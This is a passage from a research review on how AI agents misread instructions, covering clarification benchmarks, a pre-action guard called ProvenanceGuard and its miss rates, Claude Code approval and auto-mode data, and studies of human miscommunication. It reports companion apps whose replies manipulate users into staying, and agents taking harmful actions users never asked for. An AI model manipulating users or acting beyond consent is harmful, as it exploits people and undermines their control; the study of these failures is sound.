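- Do the details come from somewhere? An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. An amount of $1,700 passes if she owes two months' rent at $850, because the guard can derive it.
- Is this the only action that the evidence supports? If she writes "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so paying fails.

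For the third check, the guard doesn't show the model the agent's proposed action, since the model might otherwise try to justify it. The guard also exempts text that the agent has to compose, such as the body of an email, so it can stop an email to the wrong person but not one that makes a promise the user never intended.

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard on recorded runs from two benchmarks. For Agent-SafetyBench, they used tasks with missing information and labelled the runs by hand. WorkBench contains office tasks with known correct actions. They compared the guard with simply asking a model whether each action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models:

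| | Simple question to a model | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a bad run, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed a bad run, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Stopped a good run, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Stopped a successful run, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

ProvenanceGuard works best on unclear requests, which is what the third check is for. Putting all three checks into a single prompt already reduced missed runs on Agent-SafetyBench to 14.7%, so much of the improvement comes from telling the model what to look for. But the single prompt stopped 36.8% of successful WorkBench runs, almost three times as many as the separate checks did.

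ProvenanceGuard helps the strongest models in a different way, by stopping fewer successful runs. When simply asked about each action, GPT-5 missed only 2.3% of the bad WorkBench runs but stopped 45.2% of the successful ones. With ProvenanceGuard, it missed 7.4% and stopped 13.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage a missed action can do.

The number of needless stops is uncertain, because Agent-SafetyBench supplied only 34 good runs. Some of the successful WorkBench runs may also have started from an unclear request that the agent happened to guess correctly, and stopping those would be reasonable. But if 50 of a user's 1,000 tasks would go wrong, then at the Agent-SafetyBench rates the guard would catch 49 of them and also stop 138 of the other 950. Nearly three quarters of the stops would be unnecessary, and a user who sees that many may start approving them without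 reading them.

ProvenanceGuard might not have saved the visitor's seat. Someone staying overnight has a good reason to release a seat, the flight number comes from her booking, and her "yes" looks like evidence. The third check would help if the model realised that "yes" could refer to the session. But the guard judges each action against the agent's own plan, and if that plan already assumes she is staying overnight, giving up the seat follows from it. The ProvenanceGuard paper acknowledges this weakness. It considers having the guard work out its own plan, but that would take longer, and the guard's plan could be wrong too.

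### Giving the agent someone to ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use the chance to ask during long tasks. They started with tasks that agents could at least partly complete, including office work, software repairs and jobs that combine several online tools. A language model picked out details in each instruction and estimated how much each one mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two details and ran agents on the shortened instructions. This gave them 285 instructions.

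Agents could question a simulated user through a tool called ask_user. The simulated user was another language model that had the original instruction. It answered questions about the deleted details and told the agent to use its own judgement on anything else.

On the 100 tasks with online tools, success means that the agent completed the task at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Full instruction | Details missing, nobody to ask | Details missing, user available | Runs in which it asked |
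|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered about half or more of what these models had lost. Results varied more on the other kinds of work. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On office tasks, the user's answers added only about four to seven points for each model. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the differences between kinds of work will probably stay relevant longer than the ranking of the models.

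LHAW excludes some of the omissions that are hardest to notice. Pu and colleagues discarded any deletion that left a sensible but different task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which an agent can complete without suspecting that anything is missing. This is reasonable for a test of whether agents spot gaps. But people also forget to mention such limits in practice, and a high rate of asking in LHAW doesn't show that agents would notice these omissions.

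A model's success also depends on how a detail goes missing. In a separate comparison where the model had no user to ask, Pu and colleagues either deleted details or replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks with deletions but only 19.2% of those with vague phrases. Pu and colleagues suggest that models tend to guess confidently at what a vague phrase means, whereas a deletion can make it obvious that something is missing. This agrees with the AgentAbstain results, in which models handled missing details better than ambiguous actions.

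### Asking for approval

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 516 tasks set in nine simulated apps for email, shopping, music and other everyday purposes. Some instructions leave a choice open, some are impossible as written, and some require the user's approval under certain conditions, so an agent sometimes has to ask even when it knows exactly what to do. Another 210 tasks combine two or three of these problems.

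One combined task shows how much conversation an errand can need. A user wants to return a recent Amazon order, but she has several. When the agent asks which one, she says the last 32, although she has made fewer than 32 orders. The agent has to point this out, and she corrects the number to four. She has also asked it to check with her before returning anything gift-wrapped. It finds two gift-wrapped items, and she decides to keep the socks and return the ukulele.

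The simulated user has a list of expected questions with their answers, and tells the agent to find out or decide for itself if it asks anything else. An agent succeeds only if it completes the task and has asked every required question. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 48.6% overall:

| Task | Required questions that it asked | Share of its questions that were on the list | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
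| Impossible as written | 81.4% | 56.9% | 61.8% |
| Choice left open | 61.8% | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| Approval required | 75.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% |
| Combination | 64.6% | 64.8% | 35.7% |

Opus 4.7 was least likely to ask when the instruction left a choice open, and GPT-5.5 asked only 51.0% of the required questions in those tasks. An impossible instruction often produces an error or an empty search, but an agent asked for "the" note about workouts can find two and continue without any error. The agents missed these questions even though they had been instructed to ask for help instead of making assumptions.

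The results for approval are less reassuring than they look, because an agent can pass without recognising for itself that an action is risky. In the examples that Chen and colleagues give, the user states in advance when she wants the agent to check with her, such as when a payment doesn't match the price of an order, so the agent only has to remember and follow that instruction. The visitor's program would have had to recognise the risk itself, because she never told it to check before giving up a seat.

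Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 under different conditions to find out how much the missing answers mattered. It succeeded on 41.8% of tasks when it had to ask, 78.1% when it had all the answers from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to help. It succeeded on 85.3% of the original tasks, before the researchers introduced gaps. The comparison makes asking look somewhat harder than it is, because only the 41.8% excludes lucky guesses. When the instruction left a choice open and the user refused to answer, GPT-5.5 still completed 24.5% of the tasks.

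Agents can also misuse a good answer. Chen and colleagues found that some agents forgot the original requirements after the user replied, while others asked several questions at once and matched the replies to the wrong ones. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for similar faults in LHAW, and it found that GPT-5.2 had misinterpreted the answer in 30% of the runs in which it asked something. The most common fault across all the models they tested was a question that combined several points. A user who replies "yes" to such a question may be answering only part of it.

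### Questions that nobody needed

A model could ask every required question by asking about everything. LHAW's closest equivalent to tasks with nothing missing is a group in which agents reliably guessed the deleted detail. On office tasks of this kind, GPT-5.2 still asked in 58% of runs, compared with 74% when the detail was essential. When Pu and colleagues told it to make an explicit plan first, it asked in 88% of runs where the detail was easy to guess and 77% where it was essential. These figures are rough because the easy-to-guess group contains only 15 instructions, and two tables in the paper give different overall rates of asking for GPT-5.2 (73% and 87%).

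Chen and colleagues listed reasonable questions in advance for AppWorld-UL, and about 40% of the questions Opus 4.7 asked were not on the list. They acknowledge that some of those may have been sensible, since they couldn't list every reasonable question. AppWorld-UL also includes tasks in which asking is a mistake. For example, a user wants to hear about a coffee maker only if it exceeds her price limit, and the agent finds two that don't.

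Agents do respond when they learn how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, or that she was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. They measured progress by the share of intermediate goals that the agent reached, which was 39.3% without any questions:

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in progress |
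|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing in particular | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on something else but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 62 extra questions between the first two rows came with another 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3. A developer could therefore avoid many questions and lose few points by not telling the agent that the user is waiting to answer. Telling it that the user is very busy loses more points, because the agent then skips questions that would have helped.

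### Delays and simulated users

Pu and colleagues say that asking interrupts the user, holds up the work until she replies, and can erode her trust if it happens too often. They don't measure any of these effects directly. A simulated user answers immediately, but a real one may be in a meeting for two hours while a long task waits. An automatic check causes a much shorter delay. ProvenanceGuard took about 2.9 seconds per case with one fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a model on the researchers' own computer. With commercial models, it cost about one cent per case.

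Waiting for an answer is also less of a problem if the agent can do other work in the meantime. The travel program could have kept the seat and compared hotels until the visitor replied. Users can avoid some questions by stating their restrictions at the start, including which changes need their approval, as Huang and colleagues recommend. They haven't tested this advice, and it helps only with restrictions that the user thinks of.

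Simulated users can also be unrealistically helpful, which makes asking look more effective than it may be in practice. When Deng and colleagues first trained their clarifier, it learned to keep asking whether the customer had anything to add. The simulated customer responded by revealing the next part of its hidden instructions, so a vague question earned a high score. The researchers then trained the clarifier with a stricter customer that replied "No, that's all" to vague questions, but they still measured the final results with the more helpful one.

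Chen and colleagues checked 312 replies from their simulated user and judged only four to be wrong. They counted a reply as right if a person with the same information would have replied similarly. But a real user may not have that information in mind when the agent asks, perhaps because she has forgotten which note she meant or has not yet decided. A real user may also notice a problem and step in before the agent asks, which these simulated users can't do.

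The simulated users also have little opportunity to misread a question. In AppWorld-UL, the simulated user matches each question to a written list before answering. A simulated visitor would have had a note saying that she was flying home at 18:00, and there would have been no lecture hall to make her think of something else.

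## Experiments on how people understand an AI and are understood by it

Real people, unlike simulated users whose answers are written in advance, have to put what they want into words and then judge whether they were understood. Long before anyone gave instructions to an AI agent, psychologists had found that people are poor at judging this.

### Speakers who thought they were clear

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested 40 pairs of people, mostly students at the University of Chicago. One person in each pair read out 16 ambiguous sentences, trying to convey a meaning the experimenters had specified for each. For example, in "Angela shot the man with the gun", either Angela or the man could have the gun. The listener guessed which meaning the speaker intended. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid seeing the listener's face and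 estimated whether the listener had guessed correctly.

Speakers believed listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true rate was 61%. A listener choosing between two meanings at random would be right about half the time, so the speakers' delivery helped much less than they thought.

Accounts of the study disagree about a third figure, 46%. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon and a university news article by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, report that when speakers thought they had succeeded, they were wrong 46% of the time. According to Read the Sequences' *Illusion of Transparency*, 46% is how often speakers thought they had succeeded when the listener had misunderstood. Only the second version fits the other rates. Together with the 12% of understood sentences that speakers wrongly thought had failed,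 it gives these results for every 100 sentences:

| | Listener understood | Listener misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker thought it had worked | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Speaker thought it had failed | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

When speakers suspected a problem, they were right three times in four. But a quarter of the sentences they thought had been understood (18 of 72) were misunderstood. With an agent, these unnoticed misunderstandings would be the dangerous ones, because a person who thinks she has been understood has no reason to check before the agent acts.

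The listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so they couldn't have warned the speakers, and asking "Did you get that?" would have revealed very little. Asking the listener who held the gun would have exposed the mistake at once.

### Why the second meaning stays hidden

A sender starts with a meaning and looks for words to express it, and once she finds them, nothing prompts her to look for other meanings the words could have. Read the Sequences describes an earlier experiment in which Keysar and a colleague told one group that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and told another group that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group expected people who had never heard the idiom to give it the meaning the group had just learned.

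Knowing the intended meaning can't be the whole explanation, though. Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people and told them what each speaker had meant. These overhearers knew the intended meaning but hadn't done the speaking, and their estimate of how often listeners would understand, 56%, was slightly too low.

Keysar suggests that speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less for imagining how the words sound to someone else. Another possible reason is that speakers know which pauses and stresses they used to make the meaning clear, and expect these to work better than they do. This fits the finding that speakers overestimated themselves less with a word like "letter", whose two meanings (a piece of mail and a character of the alphabet) can't be separated by tone of voice.

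Someone typing to an agent can't rely on tone of voice, so she may be less overconfident than these speakers. But the experimenters had warned the speakers that every sentence was ambiguous, and she gets no such warning.

Familiarity seems to make people more overconfident about how well they communicate. In *Closeness communication bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues found that people using ambiguous phrases overestimated how well they were understood, more so with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. They suggest that people keep track of what a stranger may not know, but do this less with friends. Familiarity also affected listeners in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), where Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, because the familiar sounds made them more confident. An assistant that someone has used every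 day for a year, and that writes fluently in their language, might have the same effect, but this is a guess, since these experiments involved only people.

### When the listener is an AI

No experiment seems to have repeated Keysar and Henly's test with an AI as the listener, but a few come near it.

*PAIR* (2026) studied emotions instead of instructions. People talked to an AI agent that estimated how they felt. They rated its understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, and these ratings had little to do with how accurate its estimates were. Many felt understood because the agent asked follow-up questions and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. The comparison is loose, because participants never saw the estimates and were rating the conversation. Still, it suggests that an AI system can make people feel understood by responding considerately, even when it misjudges their feelings.

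Another experiment compares what people expect their instructions to do with what the instructions do. According to the newsletter writer guillermopower, in *YOUR AI DOESN’T DO WHAT YOU THINK IT DOES*, Sheer Karny and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. The designers misjudged 11 of 15 personality traits, overestimating the good ones and underestimating the rest. But the researchers judged the traits from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't directly show how often the chatbot misread an instruction.

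First-time users of agents don't know how much detail to give. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some typed only the first step of a task, expecting to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote very detailed instructions to keep the agent on track. Some who wrote little got more than they had hoped for, including one whose agent researched and organised a whole set of slides. People may conclude from such results that a short request is enough, and only learn otherwise when a task needs more detail.

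Practice may not solve this, because some of the difficulty would exist without AI. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that writing a complete request takes effort because people have to examine their own goals and uncertainties. People often know what they want but can't say it precisely, and they prefer quick results to slow planning.

Keysar and Henly's design would be easy to adapt. People would write instructions for assigned goals, predict whether an agent would interpret them correctly, and then see what it did. A second group would read the same goals and instructions and make the same prediction. If the writers were more optimistic than the readers, the act of writing would be the cause, as the act of speaking was in 2002. The size of the error would also depend on the agent. A current model might understand far more than 61% of the instructions. A writer who assumed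 that it always understood would then seldom be wrong, even if she couldn't tell which instructions it was likely to misread.

People, too, sometimes act on ambiguous instructions without asking what they mean. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), one person told another how to build something out of blocks. One builder, asked to do "the same thing" again, started without asking and then found that much of the work had to be mirrored. A language model given the same conversation asked first about the plane in which to mirror the blocks. These are selected examples and don't show how often people or models ask, but they count against assuming that a human assistant would always have asked.

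### How sure an AI sounds

A person can understand every word an AI writes and still misjudge how far to rely on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers.

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users don't normally see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave the answer it chose. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In a made-up example from the paper, the model's probability is 46% and a person's estimate is 95%.

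Readers of the multiple-choice answers were generally too confident in them and bad at telling which ones to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and calculating how often readers were more confident in the correct one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Using the model's probability | Using readers' estimates |
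|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

So the models had useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed, convincing explanations.

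In a second experiment, they had the models begin by saying that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure of the answer. They also varied the length, from a full explanation to a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The wording strongly affected readers' confidence in the answers, which was lowest when they began with "not sure" and highest when they began with "sure".

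Readers also trusted longer explanations more, although long explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones (54% on the same measure, compared with 57% for the bare statements). If this applies to permission prompts too, an agent that adds a paragraph of reasons to "May I delete this?" will get more approvals, but its user won't judge the request any better.

Steyvers and colleagues then used ratings from their second experiment to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's probability. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

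However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. An agent's user is often in a better position, because she can usually tell the agent which of five files she means if it reports that it is unsure.

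These models are old, and the questions were unusually hard for them. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that ranged from low to high confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Readers who expect a model to be right would be wrong less often with a newer model on everyday questions.

Matching the words to the model's confidence also helps only to the extent that its confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 79%, on the same measure, for one method of detecting errors across 30 combinations of model and task. In the paper's worked example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% of answers to 5%. If the model hedged those answers instead, users would get many needless warnings, much like ProvenanceGuard's needless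 stops.

### Apps that ask people not to leave

An AI's message can also change what a person does even when she understands it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and their makers usually earn more when people stay longer.

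De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user of six AI companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran 200 conversations on each app, and two people checked each reply to the goodbye for attempts to keep the user from leaving by emotional means. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained one, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had none. All the goodbyes came from the simulated user, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

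About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Twelve continued the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye. The app may have misread the user in those twelve cases, since the reply would look the same whether the model failed to recognise the goodbye or recognised it and ignored it.

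De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | Part of the reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
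| Hint of something to come | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People sent nearly 16 times as many messages after the hint as after the neutral reply. (The paper's figure of 14 includes only the increase.) In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

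Participants rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the hint, and anger was linked to sending more messages after all five manipulative replies, often to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite (42.8%), and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Some were curious (30.5%) or pushed back (14.8%), and a conversation could fall into more than one category.

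The goodbyes in the experiment may not closely resemble real ones. Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, and they had already set aside time for the study. Someone with a train to catch might leave sooner.

People may not hold the most effective reply, the hint, against the company. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one of these exchanges. They found all five manipulative replies more manipulative than a neutral one. The hint made them no more likely to say they would stop using the app, but restraint raised that rating from 46 to 74 out of 100.

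Almost everyone who answers an AI companion's "Please don't leave" with another goodbye understands the message. They keep typing out of politeness or annoyance. The plea is already clear, so removing it would help them, but rewording it would not.

### Telling a misread question from a pressing one

None of these experiments measures how often people misread a question that an agent asks just before taking an irreversible action. An agent needs that rate to work out whether a second question is worth asking. The 30% in the "Will you stay?" example was invented.

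Anyone who measures it will have to separate misreading from pressure, because both can produce a "yes" that the person regrets. Suppose participants edit a document with an agent's help and earn a bonus if an old draft still exists at the end. The agent asks some of them "Are you finished with the old draft?", which could mean that they have stopped editing it or that they no longer need it. It asks others "May I permanently delete the old draft?" In each group, half also see a plea: "Please, I've been waiting all day to tidy up." The share who say yes and lose the draft might look like this (the numbers are invented):

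| Question | Without the plea | With the plea |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you finished with the old draft?" | 30% | 38% |
| "May I permanently delete the old draft?" | 2% | 12% |

Without the plea, clear wording prevents 28 of every 30 losses, so misreading caused nearly all of them. Even with clear wording, the plea raises losses from 2% to 12%. This increase comes from pressure, because the question leaves little to misread.

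These averages don't show what happened to any one person. The experimenters could ask each participant, right after she answers, to write down what she agreed to. If she writes that she had finished editing, she misread the question. If she writes that the agent could delete the draft, she understood it and gave in. Each participant should get only one such question from the agent, since explaining her first answer would make her more careful with the next.

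She might also have changed her mind. The bonus makes that unlikely here, but people who stayed with Jessie to hear "one more thing" may have wanted to hear it. The experimenters could check this by telling each participant in neutral words what her answer will do and letting her withdraw it before it takes effect. If she understood the question and still stands by her answer, there is little reason to call it a mistake.

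## Usage records and incident reports

Companies that run AI systems have records of far more conversations than any experiment could include, and the people in them are pursuing their own goals. These records show how often agents ask questions, how often users step in, and how readily they approve what an agent proposes, but rarely what the users meant. Incident reports often include more about what users meant, because people who have lost something usually explain what they wanted.

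### When Claude Code stops and when users stop it

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company sampled 500,000 occasions on which a user interrupted the agent and 500,000 turns that it completed. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted, typically after about 45 seconds. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping into groups. The most common were:

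| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
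| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

The 13% is a share of the agent's stops. It doesn't mean that Claude Code asks about 13% of vague requests, because nobody counted the vague requests it acted on without asking. The category may also be too narrow. An agent might offer a choice between two approaches because the request left that choice open, so the share of stops that dealt with an unclear request could be close to half.

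Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users do so in about 9%. If a third of those interruptions supply context or a correction, experienced users interrupt for that reason in roughly 3% of turns. But this figure includes both cases where the agent misread a clear request and cases where the user forgot to mention something, and it leaves out corrections made after the agent had finished.

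Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is sensible for edits to a file under version control, where an earlier version is always available, but it doesn't protect against a deletion that finishes in a few seconds, before the user can intervene.

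Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked before each of these would interrupt its user less than once in a hundred actions, though recognising them in time is difficult. Claude judged each action from its context, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

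### Approving without reading

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because even a careful reader will approve 97 of every 100 proposed commands if 97 are harmless. To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

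Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second model checks actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more other prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may be more careful in real projects. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even so, if people approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown, their approval is weak evidence that they understood the prompt.

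Even a clear prompt such as "Give up your seat on the 18:00 flight?" helps only if the visitor reads it. In the travel example, a second question stopped being worthwhile once flying visitors answered it wrongly more than 42.5% of the time, and these testers answered theirs wrongly 86% of the time. A traveller asked one question in an afternoon will probably pay more attention than a tester on her fiftieth prompt, so agents have another reason to save their questions for actions that matter.

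Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. Plans may also be wrong more often or depend more on personal taste, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone.

A second model that approves actions in place of the person can also misread consent. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in Anthropic employees' sessions, and auto mode let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's saved history. The travel program made the same error when it applied a "yes" about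 a lecture to a flight.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also don't separate agents that misunderstood a request from agents that understood it and went too far.

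### Corrections in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of misunderstanding in three collections of ordinary conversations. Two of them, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain chats between people and OpenAI's models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message by what it did, such as asking for clarification or correcting a misunderstanding. Three of the researchers also labelled 30 conversations, and the model's labels agreed with theirs reasonably well.

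| Share of messages | Assistant is a model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies what the user means | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The humans in that comparison were the users talking to the models, who clarified in 6% of their messages, while the models did so in 2%. People who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the models were no worse than human assistants by this measure.

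Models and human assistants differed more clearly in how often users had to correct them. With a model, users reworded their request in 5% of their messages and corrected a misunderstanding in 18%, compared with 4% and 3% with a person. (The paper may have swapped the 5% and the 18%, because it also says that a rate of 10.7% exceeds the rate of corrections, but the total is 23% either way, compared with 7% with a person.) The models asked for clarification as seldom as human assistants did, yet users corrected or reworded about three times as often, which suggests that the models needed to ask more. However, Shaikh and colleagues warn that the collections differ in ways that make direct comparison difficult. A person playing an assistant for a study may also have received clearer requests.

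Users who had just corrected or reworded a request were more likely to do so again. In WildChat, 12% of conversations had a correction or rewording at the first opportunity, but after one such message, the chance that the next would be another was 30%. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. The AI may have misunderstood the first correction, or some tasks may be difficult throughout. Some users instead gave up on the conversation and started another. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of something they had asked in the previous half hour.

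Shaikh and colleagues also collected 1,740 opening messages from WildChat to test whether models take the initiative when they should. One unclear message, "I need to remove a heart", could come from a surgeon, a web designer or somebody with a tattoo. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded appropriately to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but asked a suitable question for only about 2% of those that needed one. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and Anthropic now trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

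### What a log leaves out

A log records words and actions, so a misreading shows up only if somebody notices and objects. If the visitor found out at the airport that her seat was gone and bought another ticket without writing back, no analysis of the conversation would count the exchange as a failure. Humphreys-Jones's diary of everyday misunderstandings had the same limitation, which remains even with a million logs.

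Logs can also make misreadings look more common than they are. Someone who writes "no, do it in JavaScript" may be correcting the assistant, or she may have changed her mind after seeing the result. A model that labels the conversation afterwards has to guess which, and it can misread her just as the assistant could.

Anthropic can't reliably group requests from its customers' agents into sessions. It could record that an agent sent an email but be unable to connect that email to a complaint an hour later. Privacy rules also prevent its researchers from reading the underlying conversations. To count misreadings properly, somebody would have to ask a sample of users what they had meant and compare their answers with what the agent did.

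### Air Inter flight 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg began to descend at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. It struck a mountain about 45 seconds later, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The accident is a well-documented example of how one short input can have two meanings, although the autopilot was not an AI in the modern sense and did not process language.

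The pilots could tell the autopilot to descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed. A button switched between the two modes, which shared the same control and the same small display window. *Airbus A320-111*, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach. If the autopilot was in vertical speed mode when he entered the number, it descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of at the angle he intended.

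In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so steeply. In the chapter on direct causes, it called it "quite probable" that the crew misunderstood the mode or made a mistake in setting the number, and "very improbable" that the equipment failed. The FAA's review goes slightly further, stating that the commission called the wrong-mode error itself highly probable.

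The aircraft displayed the number the pilots had entered, which gave them a chance to notice the mistake. But repeating an entry exposes a mistake only if the wrong meaning looks different from the right one, and here the difference was a decimal point. Airbus later changed the display so that the speed would appear as "-3300". The active mode had also been visible near the number and on each pilot's main display, where a crew with time to look could have found it.

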